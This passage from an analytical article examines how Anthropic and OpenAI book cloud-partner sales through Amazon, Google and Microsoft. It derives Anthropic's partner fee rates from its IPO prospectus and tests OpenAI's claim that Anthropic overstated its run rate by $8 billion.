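The choice between gross and net booking could still affect how much OpenAI keeps, because it may owe Microsoft 20% of these sales too. If that payment is based on reported revenue, OpenAI would owe $2 billion and keep $5 billion under gross booking, or owe $1.4 billion and keep $5.6 billion under net booking. The contract may well define revenue in its own way, and then the booking method would not affect the payment. The cap would also limit any extra cost.

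### A run rate of $50 billion or $70 billion

Partner sales have led to two different figures for OpenAI's run rate. In September, Axios and other outlets reported about $70 billion. In October, a figure of almost $50 billion emerged, based on OpenAI's usual method. Mills's sources said the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's.

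Neither Mills nor Reuters breaks down the $20 billion difference. If the whole difference comes from OpenAI booking partner sales net, then the smaller the share of those sales it leaves out, the larger the sales must be.

| Part of partner sales that OpenAI leaves out | Partner sales needed for a $20 billion gap | Direct sales, if the total is $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | $50 billion |
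| 80% | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | $67 billion | $3 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | impossible |

OpenAI started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, nearly all of it from direct sales. If those sales have not shrunk since, partner sales can be at most $50 billion, and OpenAI must leave out at least 40% of them on average. So a 30% cut for Amazon could not explain the whole gap.

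Azure sales may help explain the $20 billion gap. Since April, OpenAI has received nothing from Microsoft's sales of its models, so it leaves out all of those sales. Including them in the $70 billion would widen the gap quickly. It is also hard to attribute the whole $20 billion to Amazon and Google, because OpenAI's models had been on Amazon's Bedrock for less than four months at the end of September, and in November Kapase described the Google marketplace business as just starting.

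If the $70 billion includes Azure sales, it is not what OpenAI would report under Anthropic's method. Anthropic gets most of the money from its cloud sales and pays the partner a fee, whereas Microsoft is the principal in Azure sales and keeps all the money. The $70 billion would then be closer to what customers spend on OpenAI's models, wherever they buy them.

The lower figure can fall just because customers change where they buy. If businesses that spend $5 billion a year directly with OpenAI moved the same amount of use to Amazon, net booking with a 30% cut would lower OpenAI's run rate by $1.5 billion. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A shift to cloud partners could account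 for part of that flat run rate, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes its sales by channel.

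## How Claude is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A business that uses Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service has a contract with Anthropic but pays Amazon. Anthropic pays Amazon for running and distributing the model, and reports the customer's full payment as revenue. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

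### One sale on Amazon Bedrock

When a company uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's terms cover its account and a separate contract with Anthropic covers the model. AWS lists the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", and anyone who uses them there accepts the version of Anthropic's commercial terms dated August 18, 2025.

Anthropic also sets the price. An older, Bedrock-specific contract (Anthropic, 2024) required customers to pay AWS "at Anthropic's published rates", unless the parties agreed otherwise, and let Anthropic change those rates. The 2025 terms also refer to a published price list that Anthropic can update.

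Claude then answers the company's requests on servers that AWS runs. Under the 2024 contract, Anthropic could not see the requests or the answers. AWS told it how much each customer used the model and whether anyone had submitted harmful content. But in June 2026, AWS announced that customers who want the newest models must let Anthropic retain data for a limited period, and that this data leaves AWS's security boundary, according to *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a technology forum post by TomAnthony that quotes the announcement.

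AWS adds the $100 to the company's ordinary AWS bill. Anthropic is still the seller of record, the party that legally makes the sale, as Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the revenue immediately but has to wait for Amazon to collect the money and pass it on. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. These figures come from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained and Long Yue (2026) summarised for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The draft warned that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt Anthropic's cash flow, even though its contracts are with the customers.

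Neither company has published the payment schedule, but the unpaid bills allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. If 47% of that went through Amazon and Google, as it did over 2025 as a whole, they were selling about $350 million of Claude a month. The $545 million they had yet to collect or pass on would then be about six or seven weeks of sales.

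Some of the money may never reach Anthropic as cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover them by keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Zinner does not identify these agreements, but payments that Amazon collects from Bedrock customers are an obvious candidate. If Amazon kept those payments, Anthropic's revenue would be the same, but its debt would fall instead of its cash rising.

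### Google, Microsoft and Amazon's other routes

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), says that Anthropic has "direct contractual relationships" with customers on all three clouds and sells jointly with the cloud companies "while paying a fee to each CSP", or cloud service provider. In 2025, Zitron could not confirm whether Google also took a share of Claude sales, but the prospectus shows that it receives a fee. Each company's rate is still undisclosed.

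The known differences are mostly commercial. Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Anthropic introduced the arrangement with both Amazon and Google, but they expect Google to add much less capacity for it than Amazon. Microsoft began selling Claude later, through its Foundry service. According to the draft prospectus, Amazon and Google alone accounted for the 47% of 2025 revenue that came through clouds, so Microsoft's sales that year were probably small.

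All three companies also buy Claude for their own use or to build into their products, according to Zinner. If Microsoft buys Claude for one of its own applications, Microsoft is the customer, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to pay it a distribution fee. The application's users don't buy Claude from Anthropic, so Anthropic's revenue should be what Microsoft pays for the model, not what Microsoft charges for the application.

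Amazon offers several routes of its own. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* lists three:

- **Claude on Amazon Bedrock** provides the models inside AWS's security boundary.
- **Claude Platform on AWS** gives developers Anthropic's own platform. It includes the Claude Console, where they build and test, and new models as they launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.
- **Claude Enterprise in AWS Marketplace** is the finished assistant for a company's employees, with the bill coming from AWS.

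If Anthropic runs the second and third products itself, Amazon mainly sells them and bills customers. Amazon has a larger role in another option, announced on December 2, which lets customers run Claude in their own data centres on AI Factories, systems that AWS supplies, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The fee could reasonably differ between these routes, since Amazon does much more work on some than on others, but neither company has published a rate for any of them.

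### Anthropic's case for being the principal

Anthropic books the full $100 because it considers itself the principal in these sales. According to Long Yue, its draft prospectus justified this on the grounds that Anthropic sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service. The public facts support the first reason more strongly than the second.

Customers pay Anthropic's published rates or a price they have negotiated, and nothing in the public terms lets Amazon set its own prices.

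Responsibility for delivery is less clear. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if someone claims that Claude or its answers infringe intellectual property, and it can suspend customers who break its rules. But the 2024 contract described Bedrock as "hosted and managed" by AWS and required customers to acknowledge that Anthropic was not responsible for Bedrock. Anthropic had to go through AWS even to suspend a customer.

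The 2025 terms leave out those clauses, which appears to strengthen Anthropic's position. But these terms are weak evidence about Bedrock because they read like Anthropic's standard contract for direct customers. For example, they allow suspension for failing to pay Anthropic, but Bedrock customers pay AWS.

Anthropic may still be the principal when Amazon hosts Claude, since Amazon may simply be its subcontractor. Anthropic pays Amazon for the servers, but it is harder to tell how far Anthropic directs what happens on them. Under the 2024 contract, Anthropic could not see any requests or answers. However, Ontiveros and colleagues write that the cloud company ideally has little or no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If that is true of Bedrock, Amazon operates Claude but is not free to use it for its own purposes.

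Inventory risk depends on who pays when servers sit idle. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That would be a very large inventory risk if the commitment covers the Bedrock servers, but Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that it may not. They say Bedrock gives Anthropic capacity without a long rental contract, and Amazon takes more risk than it would by renting out the same servers for five years at a guaranteed price. Both companies may carry some of the risk, and the public terms do not show how they divide it.

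Billing and collection are the most visible parts of Amazon's role, but they matter little under the accounting rule because an agent can do both.

Anthropic has the better argument on the public terms. Amazon does not set Claude's price or sell Claude under its own contract. Anthropic's case is weakest on control over delivery, which depends on its contract with Amazon. That contract does not appear among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, as described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The exhibits include financing agreements, office leases and a chip lease, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial ones.

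### Paying for computing and for distribution

Anthropic records its two payments to the cloud companies as separate expenses. It counts the cost of the servers that answer cloud customers' requests as compute and infrastructure, and the distribution fee as sales, marketing and partnerships. Expenses in the second category "primarily consist of fees paid to channel partners", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026).

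In the draft prospectus, Anthropic counted the fees that Amazon and Google charge for distribution as a sales and marketing expense. Haranas writes that this expense excludes Anthropic's spending on cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, which is true of its spending on computing but not of these fees.

Anthropic pays far more for computing than it does in distribution fees. Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on AWS in the first nine months of 2025. Reuters put the distribution fees for Amazon and Google together at about $351 million for the whole year. The AWS bill covers everything Anthropic bought there, including computing for training new models, so only part of it is a cost of selling Claude on Bedrock.

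SemiAnalysis has the most detailed account of the Bedrock deal. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, the deal consists of a flat fee for infrastructure, a revenue share, and performance hurdles that apply once usage or spending passes certain levels. They present this as their understanding, and do not give the rates or explain which company benefits when a hurdle is met. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the contract.

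With a flat infrastructure fee, Anthropic would benefit from selling more from the same servers. If it paid $10 million for a block of servers, the fee would equal half of its sales if it sold $20 million of Claude from them, and a quarter if it sold $40 million. Amazon would also gain through its share of the larger revenue. The hurdles could then change the split between the two companies at high volumes.

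Anthropic mainly gains customers and computing capacity. A company that already uses AWS can add Claude to its existing bill and keep its security arrangements. According to the draft prospectus, the cloud companies' sales networks give Claude a reach that no single organisation could easily replicate. Bedrock also provides computing power without a long rental commitment, although Ontiveros and colleagues say it costs Anthropic more.

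The cloud companies compete with Anthropic and can see its prices and commercial terms. According to the draft, one risk is that this could influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude.

Amazon earns both the infrastructure fee and the distribution fee, and SemiAnalysis estimates that its margin on these sales is well above what it makes from only renting out servers. The sales also create demand for Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in November 2025 that these chips handled more than half of Bedrock's usage, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that its stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation of Anthropic less than half the one at which investors bought in a few months later.

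### What earlier reports said about the fee

Before the prospectus, almost everything known about the fee came from The Information. In a report that Zitron quotes, it said Anthropic had told some investors that it paid Amazon "a substantially higher percentage" than the 20% OpenAI pays Microsoft. In February 2026, it reported that Amazon had received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026). Gross profit here means what is left of the sale after Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's servers.

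Half of the gross profit is a much smaller share of the full price, and that share depends on the cost of computing. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the work of answering requests, was 38% in 2025 and reached the mid-60s by May 2026. The table applies those margins to a $100 sale, assuming that the margin on Bedrock sales before Amazon's fee matched the company average and that Amazon took exactly half of the gross profit.

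| | At a 38% margin | At a 65% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Computing | $62 | $35 |
| Gross profit before the fee | $38 | $65 |
| Distribution fee to Amazon | $19 | $32.50 |
| Left for Anthropic | $19 | $32.50 |

At the 2025 margin, the fee is 19% of the price, close to Reuters's estimate of 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales that year, which also covers Google. The Information's earlier report may have compared percentages of different amounts, since half of gross profit is a higher percentage than OpenAI's 20% of revenue but not necessarily more money per sale.

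A fee based on gross profit would also rise as a share of the price when computing becomes cheaper. This fits what happened in early 2026, when Anthropic's partner fees grew considerably faster than its cloud sales.

The split in the first column is much like the one in OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft. Amazon receives $81 of the $100 for computing and its fee, leaving Anthropic with $19, about what OpenAI got from an Azure sale of the same size. Yet Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI only $20. Patience calls the two kinds of sale "economically similar", which seems right at 2025 margins. At the 2026 margin in the second column, Anthropic does much better.

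The February report's figure for 2024 looks wrong. PYMNTS gives the cloud companies' cut of Anthropic's sales as roughly $1.3 million for 2024 and about $360 million for 2025. But according to the prospectus, fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025. Subtracting that increase from Reuters's 2025 figure of $351 million leaves about $10 million for 2024, and subtracting it from PYMNTS's $360 million leaves about $19 million. These estimates are loose, because each is a small difference between two large numbers.

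The sales figures also suggest that $1.3 million is too low. Based on the growth rate and cloud share in the draft prospectus, Anthropic sold roughly $120 million of Claude through cloud providers in 2024, so $1.3 million would have been a fee of only about 1%. A low rate is plausible for that year, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic spent more on inference than it earned, which would have left little gross profit to share. But $13 million would fit the other figures much better, and a misplaced decimal point could explain the difference.

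The Information's analysis of Anthropic's forecasts also put the fees at $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027. Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May, and its partner fees passed the full-year forecast of $1.9 billion before the end of June.

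## The partner fees in Anthropic's IPO prospectus

Anthropic paid about $35 in partner fees for every $100 that customers spent on Claude through the cloud companies in the first half of 2026, up from about $16 in 2025. Anthropic does not publish these rates, but they can be calculated from the revenue, channel and expense figures in its prospectus.

### From the draft to the listing

The figures come from three versions of the prospectus. Reuters obtained a confidential draft in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the public version on October 26, before setting a price range or the number of shares. On November 2 the company filed an amendment with third-quarter results. According to Rijo, the company filed it to update the financial statements, not to answer comments from SEC staff, and the interim statements are unaudited.

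Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

Trading began the next day under the ticker ANT. The offering overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever (Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, about $6 billion less than Anthropic, according to CBS News. Anthropic's shares closed just above $97, up 17%, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, slightly below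 the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, had given as the expected valuation in October.

The listing does not mean that the SEC endorsed gross booking. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff can question a company's accounting during their review, but the amendment reported the same first-half revenue as a week earlier, so any doubts they had about the cloud sales had not led to a restatement by then.

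### Revenue and the cloud channel

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.242 billion, 13 times the $2.545 billion of the same period in 2025.

Nolan (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had begun to slow by then. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the third quarter was the first in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. It rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

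The cloud channel accounted for 11% of revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Multiplying these shares by revenue gives cloud sales of about $124 million in 2024, $2.16 billion in 2025 and $7.82 billion in the first half of 2026. Cloud sales in those six months were more than three and a half times the total for all of 2025, but the channel's share barely rose because direct sales grew almost as fast.

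Long Yue reports that the shares through 2025 are for Amazon and Google, while the 48% that EconoTimes reports is for cloud marketplaces in general. Microsoft's sales were probably small in 2025, so this difference should have only a slight effect on that year's share.

The fee rates below exclude what Anthropic pays the cloud companies to run Claude. The filing, as quoted by Haranas, includes "infrastructure costs associated with serving customer workloads through partner channels" in compute and infrastructure rather than in sales, marketing and partnerships.

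Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the money owed to Anthropic at the end of 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. In both years, that was about 1.3 times their share of Anthropic's revenue. One possible reason is that the cloud companies pay slowly. Another is that many direct customers are subscribers who pay by card at the start of the month, so they never owe anything.

### Deriving the fee rate

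The prospectus figures include the total for sales, marketing and partnerships and the increase in partner fees, but not the total of the fees themselves. That total equals the fees of the earlier period plus the increase:

fee rate = (fees in the earlier period + increase in fees) ÷ (revenue × cloud share)

Only the earlier fees are unknown. They cannot have been large, because the whole expense line that includes them was small in that period.

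| Period | Sales, marketing and partnerships | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $43 million | 11% |
| First half of 2025 | $120 million | 10% |
| Second half of 2025 | $448 million | 13% |
| First half of 2026 | $3.17 billion | 19% |

Partner fees rose by $341 million in 2025. The line that includes them totaled $43 million in 2024, so the 2025 fees must have been between $341 million and $384 million, or 16% to 18% of the $2.16 billion in cloud sales. Reuters estimated the fees at $351 million, or 16%.

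The rate for 2024 is much less certain. If fees rose by $341 million to $351 million in 2025, they were about $10 million in 2024, or 8% of $124 million. But the $10 million is the difference between two large numbers, so if Reuters's estimate were $5 million too low, the 2024 rate would be 12%.

The filing attributes the growth of the expense line in the first half of 2026 to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners" from the first half of 2025, when the whole line was $120 million. Fees in the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and $2.82 billion, or 35% to 36% of the $7.82 billion in cloud sales. Allowing for rounding in the $2.7 billion and the 48% widens the range to roughly 34% to 37%.

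| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $386 million | $4.585 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Cloud share | 32% | 47% | 48% |
| Cloud sales | $124 million | $2.16 billion | $7.82 billion |
| Partner fees | about $10 million | about $351 million | $2.7–2.8 billion |
| Fee rate | about 8% | about 16% | about 35% |
| Fees as a share of all revenue | about 3% | about 8% | about 17% |
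| Retained revenue | about $376 million | about $4.2 billion | about $13.5 billion |

### Checking the first-half rate

Haranas reports the $2.7 billion as Anthropic's total spending on channel partners, but the filing describes it as an increase. The mistake makes little difference here because the earlier spending it leaves out is at most $120 million, which would add less than two percentage points to the fee rate.

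The same article says the whole expense line grew by $3.2 billion, or 2,540%. But the totals it gives, $3.17 billion and $120 million, differ by $3.05 billion, and only that figure matches the percentage. Elsewhere the article applies the 2,540% to partner fees alone. If that were right, fees in the first half of 2025 would have been about $106 million, and the total for 2026 would still be within the range above.

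Haranas implies that the expense line left out Amazon's and Google's distribution fees. If so, the $2.7 billion would have gone to other resellers. Those fees would equal 32% of Anthropic's revenue outside the cloud marketplaces, which was about $8.5 billion. That share is very hard to believe, especially since this revenue includes the subscriptions that Anthropic sells on its own website.

Some of the partner fees probably went to companies other than the cloud providers. According to Sacra, Anthropic also sells through software companies and consulting firms, which the term "channel partners" could include. If these resellers brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, or $1.6 billion, at a fee of 20%, they would have received about $330 million. The rate for the cloud companies would then fall from 35% to about 31%.

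Anthropic's support for consulting firms would make even less difference. The company committed an initial $100 million for 2026 to its Claude Partner Network, which pays for training, certification and joint marketing. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that money by June and recorded it as partner fees, removing those fees would lower the rate by only about one percentage point.

Whatever the mix of partners, as a group they must have received a larger share of sales than the 16% they received in 2025. At 16%, fees of $2.7 billion would require almost $17 billion of sales through partners, which is more than Anthropic's revenue from all sources in those six months.

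### Why the rate rose

If the rate had stayed at 16%, growth in the cloud channel would have brought fees to about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The higher rate added the other $1.5 billion or so. The prospectus figures do not explain why the rate rose, so the explanation that follows is inference.

The most likely cause is that partners receive a share of Anthropic's profit on each sale rather than a fixed share of the price. Such a fee takes up more of the price when the model becomes cheaper to run. The Information reported that Amazon received roughly half of the gross profit, which supports this explanation.

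One phrase in the filing also suggests that partner fees are based on profit. Anthropic warns that sales, marketing and partnerships expenses may fluctuate as a percentage of revenue with, among other things, "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". Computing costs would affect a fee based on profit, but they have no obvious bearing on a marketing budget or on a commission that is a fixed percentage of the price.

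Anthropic's computing costs fell relative to its revenue. According to Tully, the company earned less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio includes the cost of training new models, so it exaggerates the change in the margin on a single sale. SemiAnalysis's estimates of the gross margin on answering requests are closer to the margin that would apply under the contract. A fee of half that margin would be 19% of revenue in 2025 and about 32% in May 2026.

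The fit is good but not exact. The derived rate is a little lower than an even split of the profit would produce for 2025 and a little higher for 2026, even though the margin was presumably still rising in the first months of that year. Fees to other resellers could explain the excess in 2026. Google's and Microsoft's contracts may also work differently from Amazon's.

The main alternative explanation is a change in the contracts. The filing lists changes in the terms of Anthropic's distribution arrangements as another reason the expense may fluctuate. Anthropic's new spending commitment to Amazon began in May 2026, and the two companies could have revised the distribution fee at the same time. The performance hurdles in the Bedrock deal may also have given Amazon a larger share as sales grew. Both explanations are compatible with a profit share, and no public information shows how much each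 contributed.

The third quarter offers a rough test of whether fees follow profit, because computing became more expensive again. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments. If fees follow profit, they should have been a smaller share of revenue that quarter.

The published results suggest that partner fees took a smaller share of revenue in the third quarter. Subtracting compute and adjusted operating income from revenue leaves all of Anthropic's other costs, including partner fees but excluding stock compensation and donations. These costs rose by about $0.8 billion, from about $3.8 billion in the second quarter to $4.6 billion in the third. If partner fees had stayed at 17% of revenue, they alone would have risen by $0.9 billion, and Anthropic would have had to cut other spending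 while its revenue grew by 47%.

The margin in this test is thin because the second-quarter amounts are based on rounded ratios. Anthropic could also have spent less on advertising after the spring product launches, but a lower fee share is still the simpler explanation.

### Revenue after partner fees

After partner fees, Anthropic retained about $13.5 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue it reported for the first half of 2026. Retained revenue was 12 to 13 times its level in the first half of 2025, compared with 14 times for reported revenue.

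The 17% difference is larger than earlier accounts suggested. A source told Axios that net booking would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That range fits 2025, when fees were about 8% of revenue, but not the first half of 2026. Testing OpenAI's claim that Anthropic overstated its run rate by $8 billion therefore requires the fee rate for the months the claim covers.

If the first-half fee share also held in the third quarter, partner fees for the nine months would be about $5.6 billion and retained revenue about $27.6 billion. Retained revenue would be somewhat higher if the fee share did fall over the summer. If the first-half share held all year, full-year revenue of about $53 billion would mean roughly $9 billion in fees, nearly five times the $1.9 billion that Anthropic had forecast for 2026. Most of the excess would come from Anthropic selling far more than it had planned.

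Partner fees were about a sixth of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half. Computing cost $8.9 billion of the $13.5 billion in retained revenue, which left $4.6 billion for staff, marketing and other costs. These came to about $5.3 billion, so Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. Its operations still generated $3.93 billion in cash, according to Tully, because some of its expenses, such as stock compensation, do not use cash.

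At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about 18.5 times its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. Deducting 17% for partner fees lowers the run rate to about $67 billion and raises the multiple to about 22.

Deducting partner fees also changes whether Anthropic's sales would cover its computing bills. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. A year of sales at the October pace would exceed that sum by about $11 billion before partner fees, but would fall nearly $3 billion short after them. Anthropic could also draw on its cash and short-term investments, which totaled $131.9 billion at the end of September, before the IPO.

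## OpenAI's claim that Anthropic overstated its run rate by $8 billion

On April 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic had overstated its run rate by about $8 billion because of how it counted its cloud sales. Six days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus, published half a year later, makes it possible to check Dresser's number. If she meant the fees that Anthropic pays its partners, $8 billion was too high, because those fees were probably running at $5 billion a year or less. Her number is easier to defend if the cloud companies are the principals in these sales, but the public terms mostly suggest they are not.

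### The memo

The Verge obtained Dresser's memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Dresser, who had joined OpenAI in December 2025 after running the workplace messaging company Slack, wrote mostly about winning business customers. Dresser also complained that Anthropic counted revenue it shared with cloud partners too generously, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser wrote that Anthropic's methods made its "revenue look bigger than it is". Dresser claimed that OpenAI's own figures were closer to what it "would be held to as a public company". These reports give the $8 billion total but no calculation behind it.

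OpenAI had reasons to make the claim when it did. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Dresser's messages aimed to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI also told investors that Anthropic's method overstated its revenue by billions of dollars. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, partly to the same investors.

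In the same memo, Dresser described demand from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon as "frankly staggering" and wanted to make the partnership a large sales channel. Sales through Amazon's Bedrock would therefore soon raise the same accounting question for OpenAI that it accused Anthropic of answering wrongly. OpenAI replaced Dresser in August, according to a briefing listed alongside The Information's *Anthropic’s ‘First Lady’ Took a Winding Road to the Top*.

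### The replies

Anthropic had no immediate comment on the memo. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*, a person close to the company then defended gross booking to the Financial Times, saying that Anthropic acts as principal in these sales and the cloud companies only distribute Claude. In June, Anthropic gave Reuters the same reason and added that it follows established accounting practices. Neither reply addressed the $8 billion figure. Anthropic could be right about the method even if Dresser's figure is correct, because a principal books its partners' fees as revenue regardless of their size.

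Francine McKenna, the accounting professor who told Axios that similar companies can reach different conclusions, said the choice between booking sales gross or net depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and Anthropic's contract with Amazon differed on both points. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure as its own service and had exclusive rights to the technology. Amazon runs the servers for Claude on Bedrock but sells it under Anthropic's contract and at Anthropic's prices. OpenAI's decision to book Azure sales net is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic should book Bedrock sales net.

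The Next Web notes that US accounting rules permit both gross and net booking, but the terms of each contract determine which one a company must use. Booking net can be wrong, because a principal that did so would understate its revenue.

OpenAI's own figures are also partly gross. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reports revenue net of Microsoft's share only for Azure sales, and does not deduct the 20% it owes Microsoft on its own sales. The Reuters story describes OpenAI as reporting revenue after paying Microsoft, without this distinction. At OpenAI's February 2026 run rate of $25 billion, the 20% would be up to $5 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's partner fees in April. OpenAI has a good reason to count this money, because it is the principal when it sells a ChatGPT subscription, and Anthropic gives the same reason for counting its partner fees.

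Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, told Reuters that Anthropic had an incentive to list first because it could then set the pattern for how similar companies report their finances. Later events partly support his view. By September, OpenAI was giving investors a run rate of about $70 billion to make comparison with Anthropic easier, 40% more than the $50 billion its usual method produced. Dresser's claim implied that Anthropic's method had raised its run rate by about 36%, from $22 billion to $30 billion.

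The comparison backfired in October, when the lower figure came out. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* presented it as $20 billion less than investors had been led to believe.

### Two meanings of $8 billion

The $8 billion figure had already appeared in the press two days before the memo. Albergotti's source used it for the most that OpenAI would add to its run rate by booking revenue gross, while Dresser used it for the amount Anthropic should subtract from its own.

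These amounts need not be equal. OpenAI would be adding the 80% of Azure sales that Microsoft kept at the time, while Anthropic would be subtracting what its partners keep from sales of Claude. If Azure customers doubled their spending on OpenAI's models, the addition would double without changing the subtraction. The two are easy to confuse because adding $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate has the same effect on the gap between the companies as subtracting $8 billion from Anthropic's. Using OpenAI's February figure, either change turns Anthropic's lead of $5 billion into a deficit of $3 billion.

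Albergotti's version would require Azure sales of $10 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly $1.5 billion that OpenAI's audited accounts imply for 2025. The source may have meant a forecast. Alternatively, the $8 billion may have been OpenAI's estimate of how much Anthropic overstated its run rate, and someone may have explained it the wrong way round.

Morningstar's article adds to the confusion by giving Anthropic's total run rate as $8 billion, about a quarter of what the company had announced that month.

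### Checking the number against the prospectus

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Applied to a run rate of $30 billion, that is $14.4 billion of cloud sales:

overstatement = run rate × cloud share × part that partners keep

Partners would have to keep about 56% of those sales for the overstatement to be $8 billion. The fee rate derived from the prospectus is about 35%, which gives an overstatement of $5.0 billion.

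This calculation applies six-month averages to a run rate that mostly reflects March. That should matter little for the cloud share, which was 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. At a 35% fee, the share in March would have had to be 76% to produce the $8 billion overstatement OpenAI claimed.

The fee rate is less certain because it was rising. Partners received about 16% of cloud sales in 2025, and about 70% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came in the second quarter, so the 35% rate mainly reflects April to June. If the rate in March was about 25%, roughly halfway between 16% and 35%, partner fees were running at $3.6 billion a year. The $5 billion estimate is more likely too high than too low.

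Partners are unlikely to have taken 56% early in the year and less later. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. If cloud sales made up the same share of revenue in both quarters, a 56% rate in the first would have cost Anthropic almost $1.3 billion of the $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion it paid in the half-year. The rate for the second quarter would then have been about 27%. The rate would have had to jump from 16% to 56% and then fall by half within months, while computing was getting cheaper and a fee based on profit should have been rising. A partner that receives half of the gross profit also can't take more than 50% of the price, even if computing costs nothing.

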